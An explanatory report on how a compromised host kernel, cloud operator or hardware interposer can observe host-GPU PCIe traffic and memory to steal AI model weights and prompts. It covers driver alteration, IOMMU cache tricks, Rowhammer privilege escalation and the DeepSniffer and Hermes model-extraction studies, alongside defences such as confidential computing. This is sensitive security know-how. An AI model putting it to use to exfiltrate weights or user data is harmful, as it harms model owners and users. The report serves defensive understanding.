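# Observation of PCIe traffic between host and GPU by a compromised host kernel

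## How data travels between a host and a GPU, and who can watch it

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that performs many calculations in parallel, and most large AI models run on GPUs. In a typical server, the GPU is a separate device with its own memory. It depends on a host, a computer with a central processing unit (CPU), system memory and an operating system. The host loads the model, receives users' requests and passes the work to the GPU. The host and GPU exchange data over PCI Express (PCIe), a standard high-speed connection that also attaches network cards and storage drives. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, cross this connection, and so do users' prompts and the model's answers.

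The host kernel, the privileged core of the operating system that runs the physical machine, manages exchanges between the host and the GPU. On a machine that runs virtual machines (VMs), which are software-made computers sharing its hardware, the term "host kernel" also covers the hypervisor, which creates and runs them. Someone who has broken into the host kernel, or a cloud operator who runs it legitimately, therefore controls software involved in nearly every exchange with the GPU. What that person can read depends on the route the data takes and where along that route it is in plaintext (unencrypted).

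### The path of an inference job

Inference means running a trained model on new input. The host first reads the model's weights from a storage drive into system memory. A framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow then calls CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for GPU computing. According to *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), CUDA turns these calls into GPU commands and passes them to the driver, the part of the kernel that operates the device. The driver then submits the commands to the GPU over PCIe. A simple CUDA program copies its input from system memory to GPU memory, starts the computation, and copies the result back.

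Reads, writes and replies travel over the link in transaction layer packets (TLPs). A write needs one packet, with the destination address in its header and the data in its payload. A read needs a request, which carries an address and a tag, and at least one completion, which returns the data under the same tag. Either end can start the exchange. When the GPU fetches weights from system memory, for example, it sends read requests to the host and receives the weights in the payloads of the completions. Anyone reconstructing a read from captured packets has to match requests to completions by their tags.

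The CPU reaches a device through windows in its own address space. A base address register (BAR) on the device sets where each window lies. According to Miller, Henderson and Jelinek's *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, the Linux kernel's manual for driver writers, the kernel reads an address from the BAR as it discovers the device, converts it into a CPU physical address, and lets the driver map that to an address the driver can use. The driver can then read or write the device's registers much as it would memory, and the hardware turns each access into packets.

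That works well for short commands, but bulk data usually moves by direct memory access (DMA), in which the device reads or writes system memory itself, without the CPU copying the data. The driver prepares a buffer in system memory and gets an address from the kernel that the device can use. It then tells the device to start the transfer at that address.

On many machines, the device receives an address that a piece of hardware called the IOMMU translates into the buffer's real location, using mappings that the kernel has set up. The IOMMU can also refuse any access outside those mappings. The experiments in *GPUBreach* (2026) showed that a GPU under an attacker's control could reach all of the CPU's memory without an IOMMU, but only the driver memory mapped for it with one. The attack still succeeded with an IOMMU because the driver trusted values in those shared buffers, and the compromised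 GPU tampered with them to gain root-level privileges on the host.

The IOMMU gives the host imperfect protection from its devices, but it does not protect the devices from the host. On an ordinary server, the host kernel programs the IOMMU, allocates the buffers and records their addresses, so a hostile kernel can read the data in memory before the GPU fetches it.

### Links, switches and neighbouring cards

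PCIe replaced PCI, a shared bus on which all the cards used the same data and address lines, so a card could in principle read transfers meant for another. A PCIe link joins exactly two ports. The links form a tree, with the root complex at the top connecting them to the CPU and system memory. Below it there may be switches, each of which lets several devices share one link to the root complex. A switch forwards a packet only towards its destination, so an ordinary network card in the next slot does not receive the GPU's packets.

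According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PCI Peer-to-Peer DMA Support*, a packet from one device to another can pass through a switch without reaching the root port, depending on the switch's access control settings. Such a packet also bypasses the IOMMU's translation. A patch to the Linux kernel's *PCI* code addresses two ways this can go wrong when a VM has direct use of a device. A memory address that the VM gives its device might happen to fall within a neighbouring device's address range, in which case the switch delivers the packet to the neighbour. Malicious software in the VM could also cause this deliberately. The patch configures switches that support this to send such packets up to the root complex first.

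The other qualification is that devices behind one switch share the bandwidth of the link above it, so one device can detect when another is busy. *USBSnoop* (2025) describes an attack called Invisible Probe, which used a specialised network card to congest the shared lanes and measure the resulting delays. The card never received the contents of the GPU's packets, but the attackers inferred the architecture of machine-learning models running on the GPU from the delays alone. They also inferred typing patterns, which showed up when the GPU refreshed the screen.

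Some GPUs connect to the host over links other than PCIe. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, note that NVIDIA's Grace Hopper configurations let the CPU and GPU share memory over NVLink-C2C. An instrument on a PCIe slot would miss that traffic, but a host kernel that can read the shared memory would still observe it.

### What "bus scraping" means

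Bus scraping here means collecting data from host-GPU traffic, either on the PCIe link or in the memory at either end. The phrase does not appear to be an established term, and researchers mostly use "snooping" instead. Zhu and colleagues describe an attacker who snoops PCIe traffic. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) uses the term "bus snooping" in its study of how models leak through the connections around a GPU.

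The definition has to include memory as well as the link because a host kernel rarely needs the packets. Software on the CPU does not ordinarily see TLPs, but it does see the buffers they fill and empty, which hold the same data in better order and without the headers. Reading those buffers is the easiest method of observation, and the host kernel is the attacker best placed to use it.

### Four observers

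Security claims about GPU traffic often sound contradictory because they assume different attackers. It helps to keep four of them apart.

| Observer | What it controls | Where it can read plaintext |
|---|---|---|
| Host kernel running the workload directly | The driver, system memory, the IOMMU and the device's settings | System memory and GPU memory |
| Host kernel beneath a confidential VM | The hypervisor, memory the VM shares with the outside, and which devices the VM gets | Only in data that leaves the VM's private memory unencrypted |
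| Compromised guest kernel | Everything inside one VM, including its GPU driver | That VM's own memory, and its work on the GPU |
| Person with an interposer | The physical connection between host and GPU | Packets on the link, if nothing has encrypted them |

**A host kernel that runs the workload directly** is in the strongest position to observe the data. The inference software is one of its processes and the GPU driver is part of the kernel, so it can read the plaintext in several ways without intercepting PCIe traffic. Encrypting that traffic would not hinder it, because the kernel can read the data before it is encrypted.

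**A host kernel beneath a confidential VM** has lost much of that access. A confidential VM is a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host kernel. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV are the main technologies for building one on servers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) explains that each such VM has its own temporary key, which an encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller applies as data moves between the CPU and the VM's private memory. The threat model gives the attacker control of the boot firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the peripheral devices, as well as access to system memory. Even so, an attacker who reads the VM's private memory should see ciphertext.

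Devices cannot read a confidential VM's private memory, so the VM copies outgoing data into a staging buffer, an area of memory that it shares with the host and the device. This is harmless for a disk or a network card, because the VM encrypts the data first and the device only has to store or deliver it. But a GPU has to compute on the data. Gu and colleagues point out that code and data must end up in plaintext in GPU memory, and an ordinary GPU cannot decrypt what it fetches. A confidential VM using one would therefore have to put its weights and prompts into the staging buffer unencrypted, where the host kernel could read them. NVIDIA's GPU Confidential Computing (GPU-CC) addresses this by giving the VM and the GPU shared keys.

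Encryption is of little use if the customer cannot tell a real confidential VM from an imitation set up by the host. Attestation helps the customer tell them apart. The CPU or GPU produces an attestation report, a signed statement of its identity, firmware and configuration, and a verifier checks the report before anyone sends secrets to the machine. These messages may also travel through the host, so their security depends on the signatures and the verifier's checks. The host can still pause the VM, take away the GPU or switch off the machine, and Gu and colleagues list such denial of service as outside what confidential computing is meant to prevent.

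**A compromised guest kernel**, the kernel inside the VM, defeats this arrangement. Gu and colleagues observe that the VM holds all the sensitive code and data before any of it goes to the GPU, and that it has full privileges to configure the device. An attacker in the guest kernel can read the data before the driver encrypts it and the reply after the driver decrypts it. Attestation may not detect the break-in. Wang and Oswald describe attestation as a check on the initial state of a protected environment, and an attacker may exploit the guest kernel hours later. Control of one guest does not by itself give the attacker access to the host or to other customers' VMs.

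**A person with an interposer**, hardware inserted into a connection to record or alter its signals, needs no access to the software. Zhu and colleagues consider companies that sell devices containing a private AI model. They assume that the host and the GPU are each well protected, and that the buyer puts a PCIe protocol analyzer between them. On an unencrypted link, the analyzer records each packet in plaintext. It cannot record anything that stays in system memory or GPU memory, and the buyer has to work out what the packets mean. Two features of the PCIe standard help secure this link. Das Sharma (2023), in *PCIe® 7.0 Specification*, describes Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) as protecting TLPs against reading, alteration and replay, and the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) as governing how a protected environment, such as a confidential VM, starts using a device.

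One party can be several of these observers. A cloud provider's staff may control the host kernel and also be able to open the server, and the threat model for GPU-CC covers both. It excludes only the more extreme physical attacks, such as opening the GPU's package to probe the memory inside. A buyer with an analyzer may have no control of the host software. A defence that stops the buyer can still let the provider observe the traffic.

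### How much crosses, and when

Take a model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits. At two bytes apiece the weights come to 16 GB. A PCIe 5.0 link carries 32 billion bits per second on each lane, and a GPU commonly has 16 lanes, which makes 64 GB/s in each direction, the figure that Smith (2019), in *PCI-SIG Finalizes PCIe 5.0 Specification*, reported when the standard came out. The encoding of the signal takes up 2 of every 130 bits, so about 63 GB/s remains:

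16 GB ÷ 63 GB/s ≈ 0.25 seconds

The weights cross the link in about a quarter of a second at best. With 512 bytes of data in each packet, the maximum that Zhu and colleagues give, the transfer takes about 31 million TLPs. Packet headers slow it slightly, and the storage drive may slow it much more. A drive on four lanes of the same generation can supply at most about 16 GB/s, so loading from it takes at least a second. The server usually transfers the weights once, when it loads the model, and they then stay in GPU memory.

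Prompts are much smaller than the model's weights, but a new one crosses to the GPU with every request. Software on the host first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. At four bytes per number, a prompt of 1,000 tokens is about 4 KB and fits into eight packets. Four million such prompts would equal the volume of the weights. Replacing tokens with numbers is not encryption, because anyone who has the model's token list can turn the numbers back into text.

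An observer limited to the link therefore has to be in place during loading to capture the weights, but can start collecting new prompts at any time. A hostile host kernel can trigger another load by restarting the inference server, and someone with physical access can do so by power-cycling the machine.

The pattern also changes when a model is too large for the GPU's memory. Operators can then keep some of the weights in system memory and send them to the GPU as needed, which is called offloading. Wang and Oswald note that NVIDIA's GPUs have long been able to use host memory over PCIe, both directly and through Unified Memory, a CUDA feature that gives the CPU and GPU a common address space. Suppose half of the 16 GB stays on the host. Producing one token normally requires a pass through all the weights of a model like this, so 8 GB would cross the link in each pass. That takes at least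 0.13 seconds, which limits a single conversation to about eight tokens per second. Even an observer who arrives long after loading can collect half the model in one pass. Some inference software avoids this traffic by running the offloaded layers on the CPU. Only intermediate results then cross the link, but the offloaded weights stay in system memory the whole time.

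## A GPU server without encryption

If a server runs inference without confidential computing, an attacker who controls its host kernel has little need to observe PCIe traffic. The kernel can read the inference program's memory, which contains the weights during loading and users' prompts after the program decrypts them from the network. The weights are also in a file on a storage drive. If the operator encrypts the drive, decryption usually happens in the kernel or in memory that the kernel can read.

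The ways to observe the GPU's traffic still differ in what they reveal after loading has finished, how easy they are to detect, and which defence blocks them.

| Route | What it yields | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer buffers in system memory | Weights during loading, inputs and outputs as they pass | Encrypting data before it enters memory that the host can read |
| An altered GPU driver | Commands, the location of every buffer, and the data in them | Running the driver inside a confidential VM and encrypting what leaves it |
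| GPU memory through a BAR window | Weights at any time after loading, inputs, intermediate results and outputs | A GPU that blocks the host's access to its memory |
| IOMMU mappings that let a second device read the buffers | The same data as the transfer buffers | The same encryption as for the transfer buffers |
| Changed PCIe routing or peer-to-peer settings | GPU memory, or packets that the kernel diverts to another device | A GPU that blocks access by other devices, with encrypted packets or locked routing |

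### Reading the transfer buffers

A GPU normally fetches data by DMA from memory that stays in one place, so the driver locks a transfer buffer in system memory before it gives the GPU an address. If a program's data is in ordinary memory, which the kernel can move, CUDA first copies it piece by piece into a locked buffer. An attacker in the kernel can use the kernel's records to find these locked buffers.

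A compromised kernel has little time to copy the model from the buffer. If CUDA loads the 16 GB model from the earlier example through a 64 MB buffer, it fills the buffer 250 times, and at 63 GB/s each piece lasts about a millisecond before the next overwrites it. Copying the model file is far easier. Prompts and answers are small enough to copy from the buffers, but the program's own memory also holds them, as text instead of token numbers.

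No setting on an ordinary server blocks this route. The IOMMU checks memory accesses by devices, so it doesn't stop an attacker who reads memory with the CPU. Some processors can encrypt all of system memory under one key, which helps against a thief who removes the memory modules, but they decrypt the data for any software with permission to read it, including the kernel. Preventing the kernel from reading the data requires a confidential VM and a way to encrypt whatever the VM passes to the GPU.

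### Altering the driver

An attacker who controls the driver does not have to search for buffers. According to *GPUBreach*, NVIDIA's kernel driver allocates GPU memory, submits commands and manages data transfers. It also builds the GPU's page tables, which translate the addresses that GPU programs use into locations in memory. An altered driver could therefore log the commands, copy each buffer before the GPU fetches it, or give one program access to another's GPU memory.

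In *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (2017), Zhu, Kim and colleagues showed that such an alteration was practical. They assumed an attacker who could briefly load a module (add-on code) into the Linux kernel. Their module changed NVIDIA's driver in memory while the system was using it, then unloaded itself. Most of the driver was closed-source, but NVIDIA shipped the part containing the memory-mapping functions as source code, which made those functions easier to find.

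They wanted to let an unprivileged GPU program read and change the host's memory, the reverse of bus scraping, so that an attacker could keep control after losing access to the kernel. With the altered driver in place, one test program raised the privileges of a chosen process, and another changed a running process's code. An attacker who can alter the driver to expose host memory can also alter it to expose data on its way to the GPU.

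The same researchers attacked the GPU's microcode, the low-level software on small processors that manage the card. The driver loaded this software whenever it initialised the GPU, so an attacker with kernel access could substitute an altered version. The altered microcode could read and write GPU and host memory. It waited for a signal from an ordinary GPU program and then raised the privileges of a command shell. The researchers found no trace of it in system or GPU memory.

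Zhu, Kim and colleagues built the full attack only on an open-source driver, using a Tesla C2075. On NVIDIA's own microcode, they confirmed only that they could insert simple code. By then, NVIDIA had begun requiring signed microcode, starting with its Maxwell GPUs. On the later Pascal GPUs, most of the small processors that run the microcode denied unsigned code access to physical memory. The researchers expected the change to complicate or prevent their attack, so the microcode result is mainly of historical interest.

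Signatures protect the driver less. Linux can refuse to load a module without a valid signature, which makes it harder to get hostile code into the kernel. But an attacker already in the kernel can change the driver after Linux has checked it. Software that scans the kernel for altered code might detect the change, although the attacker could restore the original code between uses.

### Reading GPU memory

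Once the weights are loaded, they may remain only in GPU memory. The host kernel can read them there because one of the BAR windows on an NVIDIA GPU gives access to the card's memory. On older cards, this window was often much smaller than the memory, so software had to move it to reach different parts. Many server GPUs can now expose all of their memory at once. Reading through the window is slow because every read makes a round trip over the link, but an attacker who controls the driver can make the GPU copy the data to system memory by DMA instead.

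The attacker has to locate the data in GPU memory. The driver's page tables show which parts of the memory belong to which program, and the attacker can also search the memory directly. Zhu, Kim and colleagues found a running program's code by scanning GPU memory for its instructions, which took their prototype 3.1 seconds. A similar search could find weights if the attacker already knew part of the model. Reading GPU memory doesn't require the attacker to be present when the model is loaded, and it also exposes the intermediate results that the model keeps for conversations in progress.

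Keeping a secret out of GPU memory may not protect it either. PixelVault, an earlier research proposal, stored a master encryption key in the GPU's registers, the small, fast stores inside the processor. Its designers expected the key to stay secret even if an attacker later gained complete control of the machine, provided the machine started in a trustworthy state. Zhu, Kim and colleagues tested the assumptions behind this design on two older generations of NVIDIA GPU. They replaced the instructions of a running GPU program, which PixelVault's designers had thought impossible. They also attached NVIDIA's debugger to a program that was encrypting data and read the key from its registers.

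PixelVault depended partly on missing software features. The CUDA version it used could not attach a debugger to a program without debugging information, but the next major version could. The host controls an ordinary GPU, so a defence has to be a restriction built into the GPU that the host cannot lift. GPU-CC includes one, a hardware firewall that blocks the host's access to protected GPU memory.

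### Giving a second device access

The kernel can also have another device read the transfer buffers. The IOMMU can hold separate mappings for different devices, and the kernel can add the GPU's buffers to a network card's mappings. The card could then read the data by DMA and send it to another machine without a program on the CPU copying it. This requires a card that will read from addresses the attacker supplies, such as one built for remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which machines read each other's memory over a network. The attacker would get only data that the CPU could also read, and would face the same timing problem, but could use this method to evade security software that watches the CPU.

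The IOMMU does not prevent this, because the attacker programs it. An administrator could in principle find the extra mapping by inspecting the IOMMU's tables, but Zhu, Kim and colleagues knew of no security tool that did so. They also showed how a mapping could escape inspection, using the cache in which the IOMMU keeps recent translations. They created a malicious mapping, had the GPU use it so that it entered the cache, and then erased it from the tables. The GPU could still reach the memory through the cached copy.

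How long the copy lasted depended on how Linux managed the cache. In "strict" mode, Linux removed each translation as soon as a driver released it but left the others in place, including the malicious one. In "deferred" mode, the default when the IOMMU was on, Linux kept old translations for up to 10 milliseconds and then cleared the whole cache. The attack therefore worked in strict mode but not in deferred mode, although people had considered strict mode safer. An attacker with kernel access could switch a machine from deferred to strict.

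On a machine with one idle remote login, the cached copy was still there after 24 hours, when the researchers stopped the test. The copy lasted an hour while the machine played web radio and a minute while it streamed video at about 2 megabits per second, because the network card's translations competed for space in the cache. The attack failed with higher-quality video. In the radio test, the researchers kept the copy in the cache for 10 hours by having the GPU use the mapping once an hour.

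In a 2016 preprint of the paper, Zhu, Kim and colleagues wrote that the IOMMU hardware of the time could have stopped all their attacks, and blamed the way Linux 3.16 managed it. Those measurements may not apply to a current kernel.

The IOMMU also has to be on. In 2017 several major Linux distributions left Intel's IOMMU disabled, partly because it slowed data transfers, and direct transfers between NVIDIA GPUs required it to be off. In "pass-through" mode, the affected devices used physical addresses directly, with no permission checks. More recently, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a press report that the default BIOS settings leave the IOMMU off.

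### Peer-to-peer transfers, multicast and mirroring

A second device can also read GPU memory directly. *GPU peer-to-peer techniques applied to a cluster interconnect* (2013) tested a network card called APEnet+ that sent read requests straight to a GPU over PCIe. NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA supports similar transfers between GPUs and network cards, which let GPUs in different machines exchange data without passing it through the CPU. A hostile kernel could use this feature to let a network card read GPU memory that contains someone else's model. The card and the GPU must both support such transfers, and the hardware between them must allow packets through. Servers built for large AI models often meet these conditions.

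Rerouting the packets is more awkward. Switches forward reads and writes according to address ranges that software sets. *Readout method based on PCIe over optical fiber* (2018), which describes equipment for collecting data from a physics detector, notes that software on the server can configure the PCIe switch chip through its upstream link. An attacker might use this kind of access to send packets meant for the GPU to another device, but the job would then fail unless that device passed them on to the GPU.

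*EMOGI* (2020) shows what such a device can observe. The researchers connected a programmable chip to a GPU through a PCIe switch, made the chip look like a large block of memory, and gave a GPU program an address in that block. The chip recorded the number and sizes of the GPU's read requests. It saw only requests the GPU had addressed to it, not a copy of the GPU's exchanges with the host. To spy on an inference job this way, a hostile kernel would have to replace the real buffer's address with the chip's and make the chip supply the right data, which would be harder than simply reading the buffer.

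PCIe also has an optional multicast feature, which comes closer to a wiretap. A switch that supports it can copy a write to several ports if the write's address is in a range that software has reserved for multicast. Multicast does not apply to reads or their completions, so it cannot copy weights loaded in the usual way, where the GPU sends read requests and the weights return in completions. It could in principle copy commands that the CPU writes to the GPU, or results that the GPU writes to system memory. The kernel would have to make those writes use multicast addresses, and a second device would have to accept the copies.

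Network switches have a more general feature, port mirroring. *Enabling efficient application monitoring in cloud data centers using SDN* (2019) describes how a switch sends copies of messages to a second destination, where a monitoring program can analyse them. PCIe has no standard equivalent, although a manufacturer could build one into its switches for debugging.

No research paper found so far demonstrates the use of multicast or mirroring to copy GPU traffic, though manufacturers' manuals or conference talks might describe it. Multicast could plausibly expose some of the traffic, and whether mirroring could do so depends on the switch. Access control settings on a switch do not remove the risk, since a hostile kernel can usually change them. HIX, an early research design for protecting GPU work from an untrusted operating system, prevents such changes by locking the routing.

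### When the link matters

An attacker has more reason to watch the PCIe link when they cannot read the memory of either the host or the GPU. In *Hermes Attack*, the buyer could read neither and had to reconstruct the model from packets captured with a protocol analyzer.

Direct transfers between devices are a partial exception. *Design of a Hybrid Modular Switch* (2017) notes that a PCIe peer-to-peer transfer goes from one device to another without involving the CPU or main memory. If a storage drive sends weights to a GPU this way, they cross the PCIe link without ever appearing in system memory. The host kernel may still be able to read them from the drive beforehand or from the GPU's memory afterwards.

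Observing the link becomes essential to an attacker when the host's memory and the GPU's memory are protected but the connection between them is not. For example, a confidential VM might let a GPU read its private memory directly, while the GPU blocks access by the host and the packets cross the link in plaintext. The host kernel cannot read the data in either memory, so a hostile kernel has a reason to try rerouting packets or copying them by multicast. A person with an interposer can read all the data that crosses the link. Encrypting the packets would hide their contents from both.

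### How an attacker can reach the kernel

Everything so far assumes that the attacker already controls the host kernel. *GPUBreach* demonstrated one way to gain that control from an ordinary program with permission to use the GPU. The attack relies on Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. Reading one row of memory cells rapidly and repeatedly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, even if the program has no permission to change them.

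The researchers, at the University of Toronto, flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which gave their program read and write access to all of the GPU's memory. They could then copy cryptographic keys and the weights of a large language model. This required no control of the host kernel, so a malicious program on a shared GPU can steal a model before it attacks the host. Their attack on the driver then gave them a root shell, a command line with full administrative rights, even with the IOMMU on. An attacker with that much control can use the routes described above.

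The test machine had an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, the whole compromise took less than 20 seconds. Schneier quotes a report that dates the announcement to 3 April 2026, a day after two other teams presented Rowhammer attacks on NVIDIA GPUs. The other teams' attacks needed the IOMMU to be off.

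GPUBreach needed the card's error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra bits with the data so that the GPU can correct one flipped bit in a small group and detect two. It takes up some memory and slows the card somewhat. The researchers found two cloud providers that rented out cards of this type with ECC disabled by default.

Turning on ECC looked like an adequate answer for only a few months before *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the same university, achieved privilege escalation on an A6000 with ECC on. With ECC off, its method caused about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 45 for GPUBreach. At such rates, some groups of data suffer two or three flips, which is more than ECC can correct.

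The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that, with ECC on, the attack gives a root shell on all four workstation cards in the study. That goes further than the paper, because Lin and colleagues ran their ECC tests only on the A6000. The other three cards were in the cloud, and the provider did not let them turn ECC on.

Data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), such as the A100 and H100, appear less exposed but have not been shown to be immune. The Next Web reports that the researchers found no bit flips on HBM, and that NVIDIA found none on HBM2e, a version of HBM. Hellstrom (2025), in *Rowhammer Is Coming For Your NVIDIA HPC Cards*, adds that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell cards have ECC built into the memory chips and enabled by default. The Next Web treats the A100's exposure as unresolved because another outlet reported that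 the privilege escalation could still work on it.

Some data-centre GPUs use GDDR6, so the "data-centre" label does not by itself rule out vulnerability. OSG (2026), a security notice to the operators of a shared research computing network, lists the A10 as one of these GPUs, though NVIDIA has not confirmed that it is vulnerable. GPUBreach reports no real bit flips on the L4, another data-centre GPU, but its attack on the driver worked there with simulated flips. That part of the attack does not depend on the GPU model.

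The sources disagree about how much the IOMMU helps. OSG summarises NVIDIA's advice as using ECC and the IOMMU together, and reports NVIDIA's view that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the attack on the host. The GPUBreach attack succeeded with the IOMMU on, and Lin and colleagues also assume it is on. GPUBreach recommends that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted. It lists as unknown whether the attack works against a GPU in confidential-computing mode.

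## Reconstructing neural networks from captured bus traffic

Reconstructing a working model from the packets recorded between a host and a GPU takes considerable effort. DeepSniffer (posted in 2019, published in 2020) inferred a network's design without reading any of its data, and Hermes (posted in 2020, published in 2021) recovered whole models, including the weights. Both studies assumed physical access to the machine, so their results do not transfer directly to an attacker in the host kernel.

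### Why packets are not yet a model

A neural network consists of layers, each performing one kind of calculation on the output of earlier layers. To copy a network, an attacker needs its weights and its architecture (the types, sizes and connections of its layers). On an unencrypted link the weights cross in plaintext, but the packets contain no labels marking them as weights or identifying their layer.

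Reconstructing a network from captured traffic was difficult partly because NVIDIA had not documented the format of its GPU commands, and the CUDA software that produced them was closed-source. Wang and Oswald note that research on GPU attacks often depends on reverse engineering for this reason.

The layer types are also missing from the traffic. A framework on the CPU chooses one or more GPU routines to carry out each layer, and the GPU receives only the machine code of those routines and the commands to start them. (GPU programmers call these routines "kernels", but they are unrelated to the operating system's kernel.) An observer can capture the code for a convolution, a common operation in image recognition, without knowing that the code computes one.

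The attacker then has to put the packets in order, because replies to different PCIe read requests may not arrive in the order of the requests. The packets also carry physical addresses. A block of data that looks continuous to a program may be scattered across physical memory, so a jump in the addresses does not reliably mark the end of the block.

Across the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, 1 to 2% of the captured packets helped to reconstruct the model. When they ran a small digit-recognition model on a single image, for example, one of their GPUs generated 1,077,756 data packets, of which about 20,000 were useful. Much of the rest came from signals that the CPU sends to initialise the GPU and synchronise the two processors.

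### DeepSniffer: the architecture without the data

*Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* is the 2019 version of DeepSniffer. Its attacker watches both PCIe and the bus between the GPU and its own memory. PCIe events show when each GPU routine starts and finishes, and how much data the host copies. The memory bus shows the address and time of each read and write. The attacker never sees the data itself, so the researchers argued that encrypting it would not stop the attack.

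The attacker uses these observations to work out how long each routine ran, how much data it read and wrote, and how far back in the sequence its input was produced. These measurements are often ambiguous. When the researchers classified each routine in isolation, they got about 30% wrong, and the error rate was higher for more complex networks.

They improved on this with a technique from speech recognition, which uses the surrounding words to interpret an unclear sound. Neural network layers also follow patterns. For example, a fully connected layer rarely comes straight after a convolution. They generated 8,500 random networks, trained a recogniser on 80% of them and used the rest for validation, then tested it on well-known image-recognition models.

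The error rate is the number of layers an attacker would have to add, remove or change to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the number of layers in the real one. It was 0.020 for VGG16, a simple chain of layers, and between 0.040 and 0.068 for three versions of ResNet, whose layers also have shortcut connections. It reached 0.132, or about 13 mistakes per 100 layers, for NASNet, the most complex model. The method tolerated some noise. On the validation networks, 30% random noise in the read and write volumes raised the error rate from about 0.08 to 0.16.

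To find the connections between layers, the researchers looked for routines that read from addresses an earlier routine had written to. They estimated layer sizes from the volume of data. Several combinations of sizes often fit the same traffic, so the architecture they recovered was similar to the original but not identical. They did not recover any weights.

Even the extracted architecture was useful for crafting adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a model give a particular wrong answer. The researchers trained substitute models with this architecture and used them to design images against a ResNet18 model. These images succeeded 75.9% of the time, compared with 43% for images designed using other ResNet models and 14.6 to 25.5% for images designed using models from unrelated families.

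The study's main weakness is that it emulated the snooping with NVIDIA's profiling software on a Tesla K40 and did not attach a probe to a bus. *DeepSniffer*, the 2020 version by Hu, Liang and colleagues, likewise relied on the GPU's performance counters, which record statistics about its activity. A real probe might miss events or record them wrongly in ways that random noise does not reproduce.

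However, the emulation matches a kernel attacker's situation more closely than a probe would. Profiling software runs on the host, and anyone who controls an ordinary GPU's driver can collect the same statistics. On an unprotected server, such an attacker would have little use for them because they could simply read the weights. The statistics matter more when the data is encrypted, because encryption can leave the timing and size of transfers visible.

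### Hermes: whole models from a PCIe analyser

Zhu and colleagues aimed to recover both the weights and the architecture. Their attacker was the device buyer described earlier, and the seller had protected the host with measures such as secure boot, disk encryption and a trusted execution environment. The attack applies to machines on which software attacks on the host have failed, so it is not direct evidence about a compromised kernel.

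In the attack's offline phase, the attacker studies models whose contents are already known. The researchers ran such models on the same kind of GPU and compared the captured traffic with the output of NVIDIA's profiler to learn which commands move data and which start a routine. They also built a database that matched the machine code of each routine to a type of layer. This worked because most frameworks take their routines from the same NVIDIA libraries, so the code is much the same from one model to the next.

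In the online phase, the attacker captures the traffic of the unknown model as it processes one image. Software puts the packets back in order and discards the irrelevant ones. The commands that start routines contain the addresses of their inputs and outputs, which show how data flows from one routine to the next. The database supplies the layer types. To find a layer's weights, the software looks for the transfer that wrote data to the address the layer's routine reads from.

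The researchers reconstructed three image-recognition models on each of three NVIDIA consumer cards, a GeForce GT 730, a GTX 1080 Ti and an RTX 2080 Ti, all connected over PCIe 3.0. Each model's three copies had the same accuracy as the original on 10,000 test images.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy of original and copies | Time to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 544,522 | 98.25% | 5–11 minutes |
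| VGG16 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 11–17 minutes |
| ResNet-20 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 6–10 minutes |

The times cover only the analysis of the captured packets, not the offline phase, which took extensive reverse engineering. Matching accuracy does not strictly prove that every weight was identical, but significant errors would probably have shown up in at least one of the nine copies. The copies lacked dropout layers, which do nothing outside training. The attack also could not recover settings used only in training, such as the learning rate.

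Zhu and colleagues considered several defences besides encryption. Sending decoy commands from another process would not work well, because the attacker could use GPU channel information to tell the two processes' commands apart. Disguising the commands would make the attack harder without preventing it. Moving some layers to the CPU would hide them but slow the model considerably. Encrypting the link was the obvious remedy, but consumer GPUs of the time did not support it.

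### What changes for an attacker in the kernel

On an unprotected server, a kernel attacker can skip nearly all of this work. The model file usually contains the name and shape of each block of weights, and the inference program's memory shows how the layers connect. Even an attacker who reads only the transfer buffers has an easier task than one with an analyser, because the buffers hold the data in order, the kernel's page tables show how scattered pieces of memory belong together, and calls to the driver show where each transfer begins and ends.

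The figure of 5 to 17 minutes therefore doesn't indicate how fast a kernel attacker could steal a model, which might take seconds if the attacker can copy a file. The risks of detection also differ. A passive analyser leaves no trace in the host's software, but someone has to open the machine to install it. A kernel attacker can work remotely but may leave traces in logs or altered code.

Hermes is more relevant to a host kernel beneath a confidential VM that uses an ordinary GPU. The kernel cannot reach the framework and driver inside the VM, but data and commands for the GPU pass through the staging buffer unencrypted. The kernel would see roughly what Zhu and colleagues saw, including unlabelled weights and machine code without layer names, and could interpret them with the same kind of database. It would not have to sort packets. Zhu and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but most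 of their method does not depend on capturing the data with an analyser.

### Large language models on data-centre GPUs

Neither study included a language model. The largest model in the Hermes experiments had 15 million parameters, and a language model with 8 billion has more than 500 times as many. Zhu and colleagues expected their method to work on any model, but acknowledged that the analyser's memory was a limit. The analyser could store 4 GB of traffic in each direction, and a version of VGG16 of about 500 MB generated slightly more than 4 GB, at least eight times the model's size.

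The weights alone of the 16 GB model from the earlier examples would take up four times that limit. Zhu and colleagues pointed to an analyser with up to 64 GB of memory, which could hold the weights if there were not too much other traffic. They also suggested, but did not try, capturing a model in overlapping parts over several runs. The analyser would also have to keep up with a faster link, since each PCIe 5.0 lane carries four times as much data as a PCIe 3.0 lane. A model split across eight GPUs may need eight analysers.

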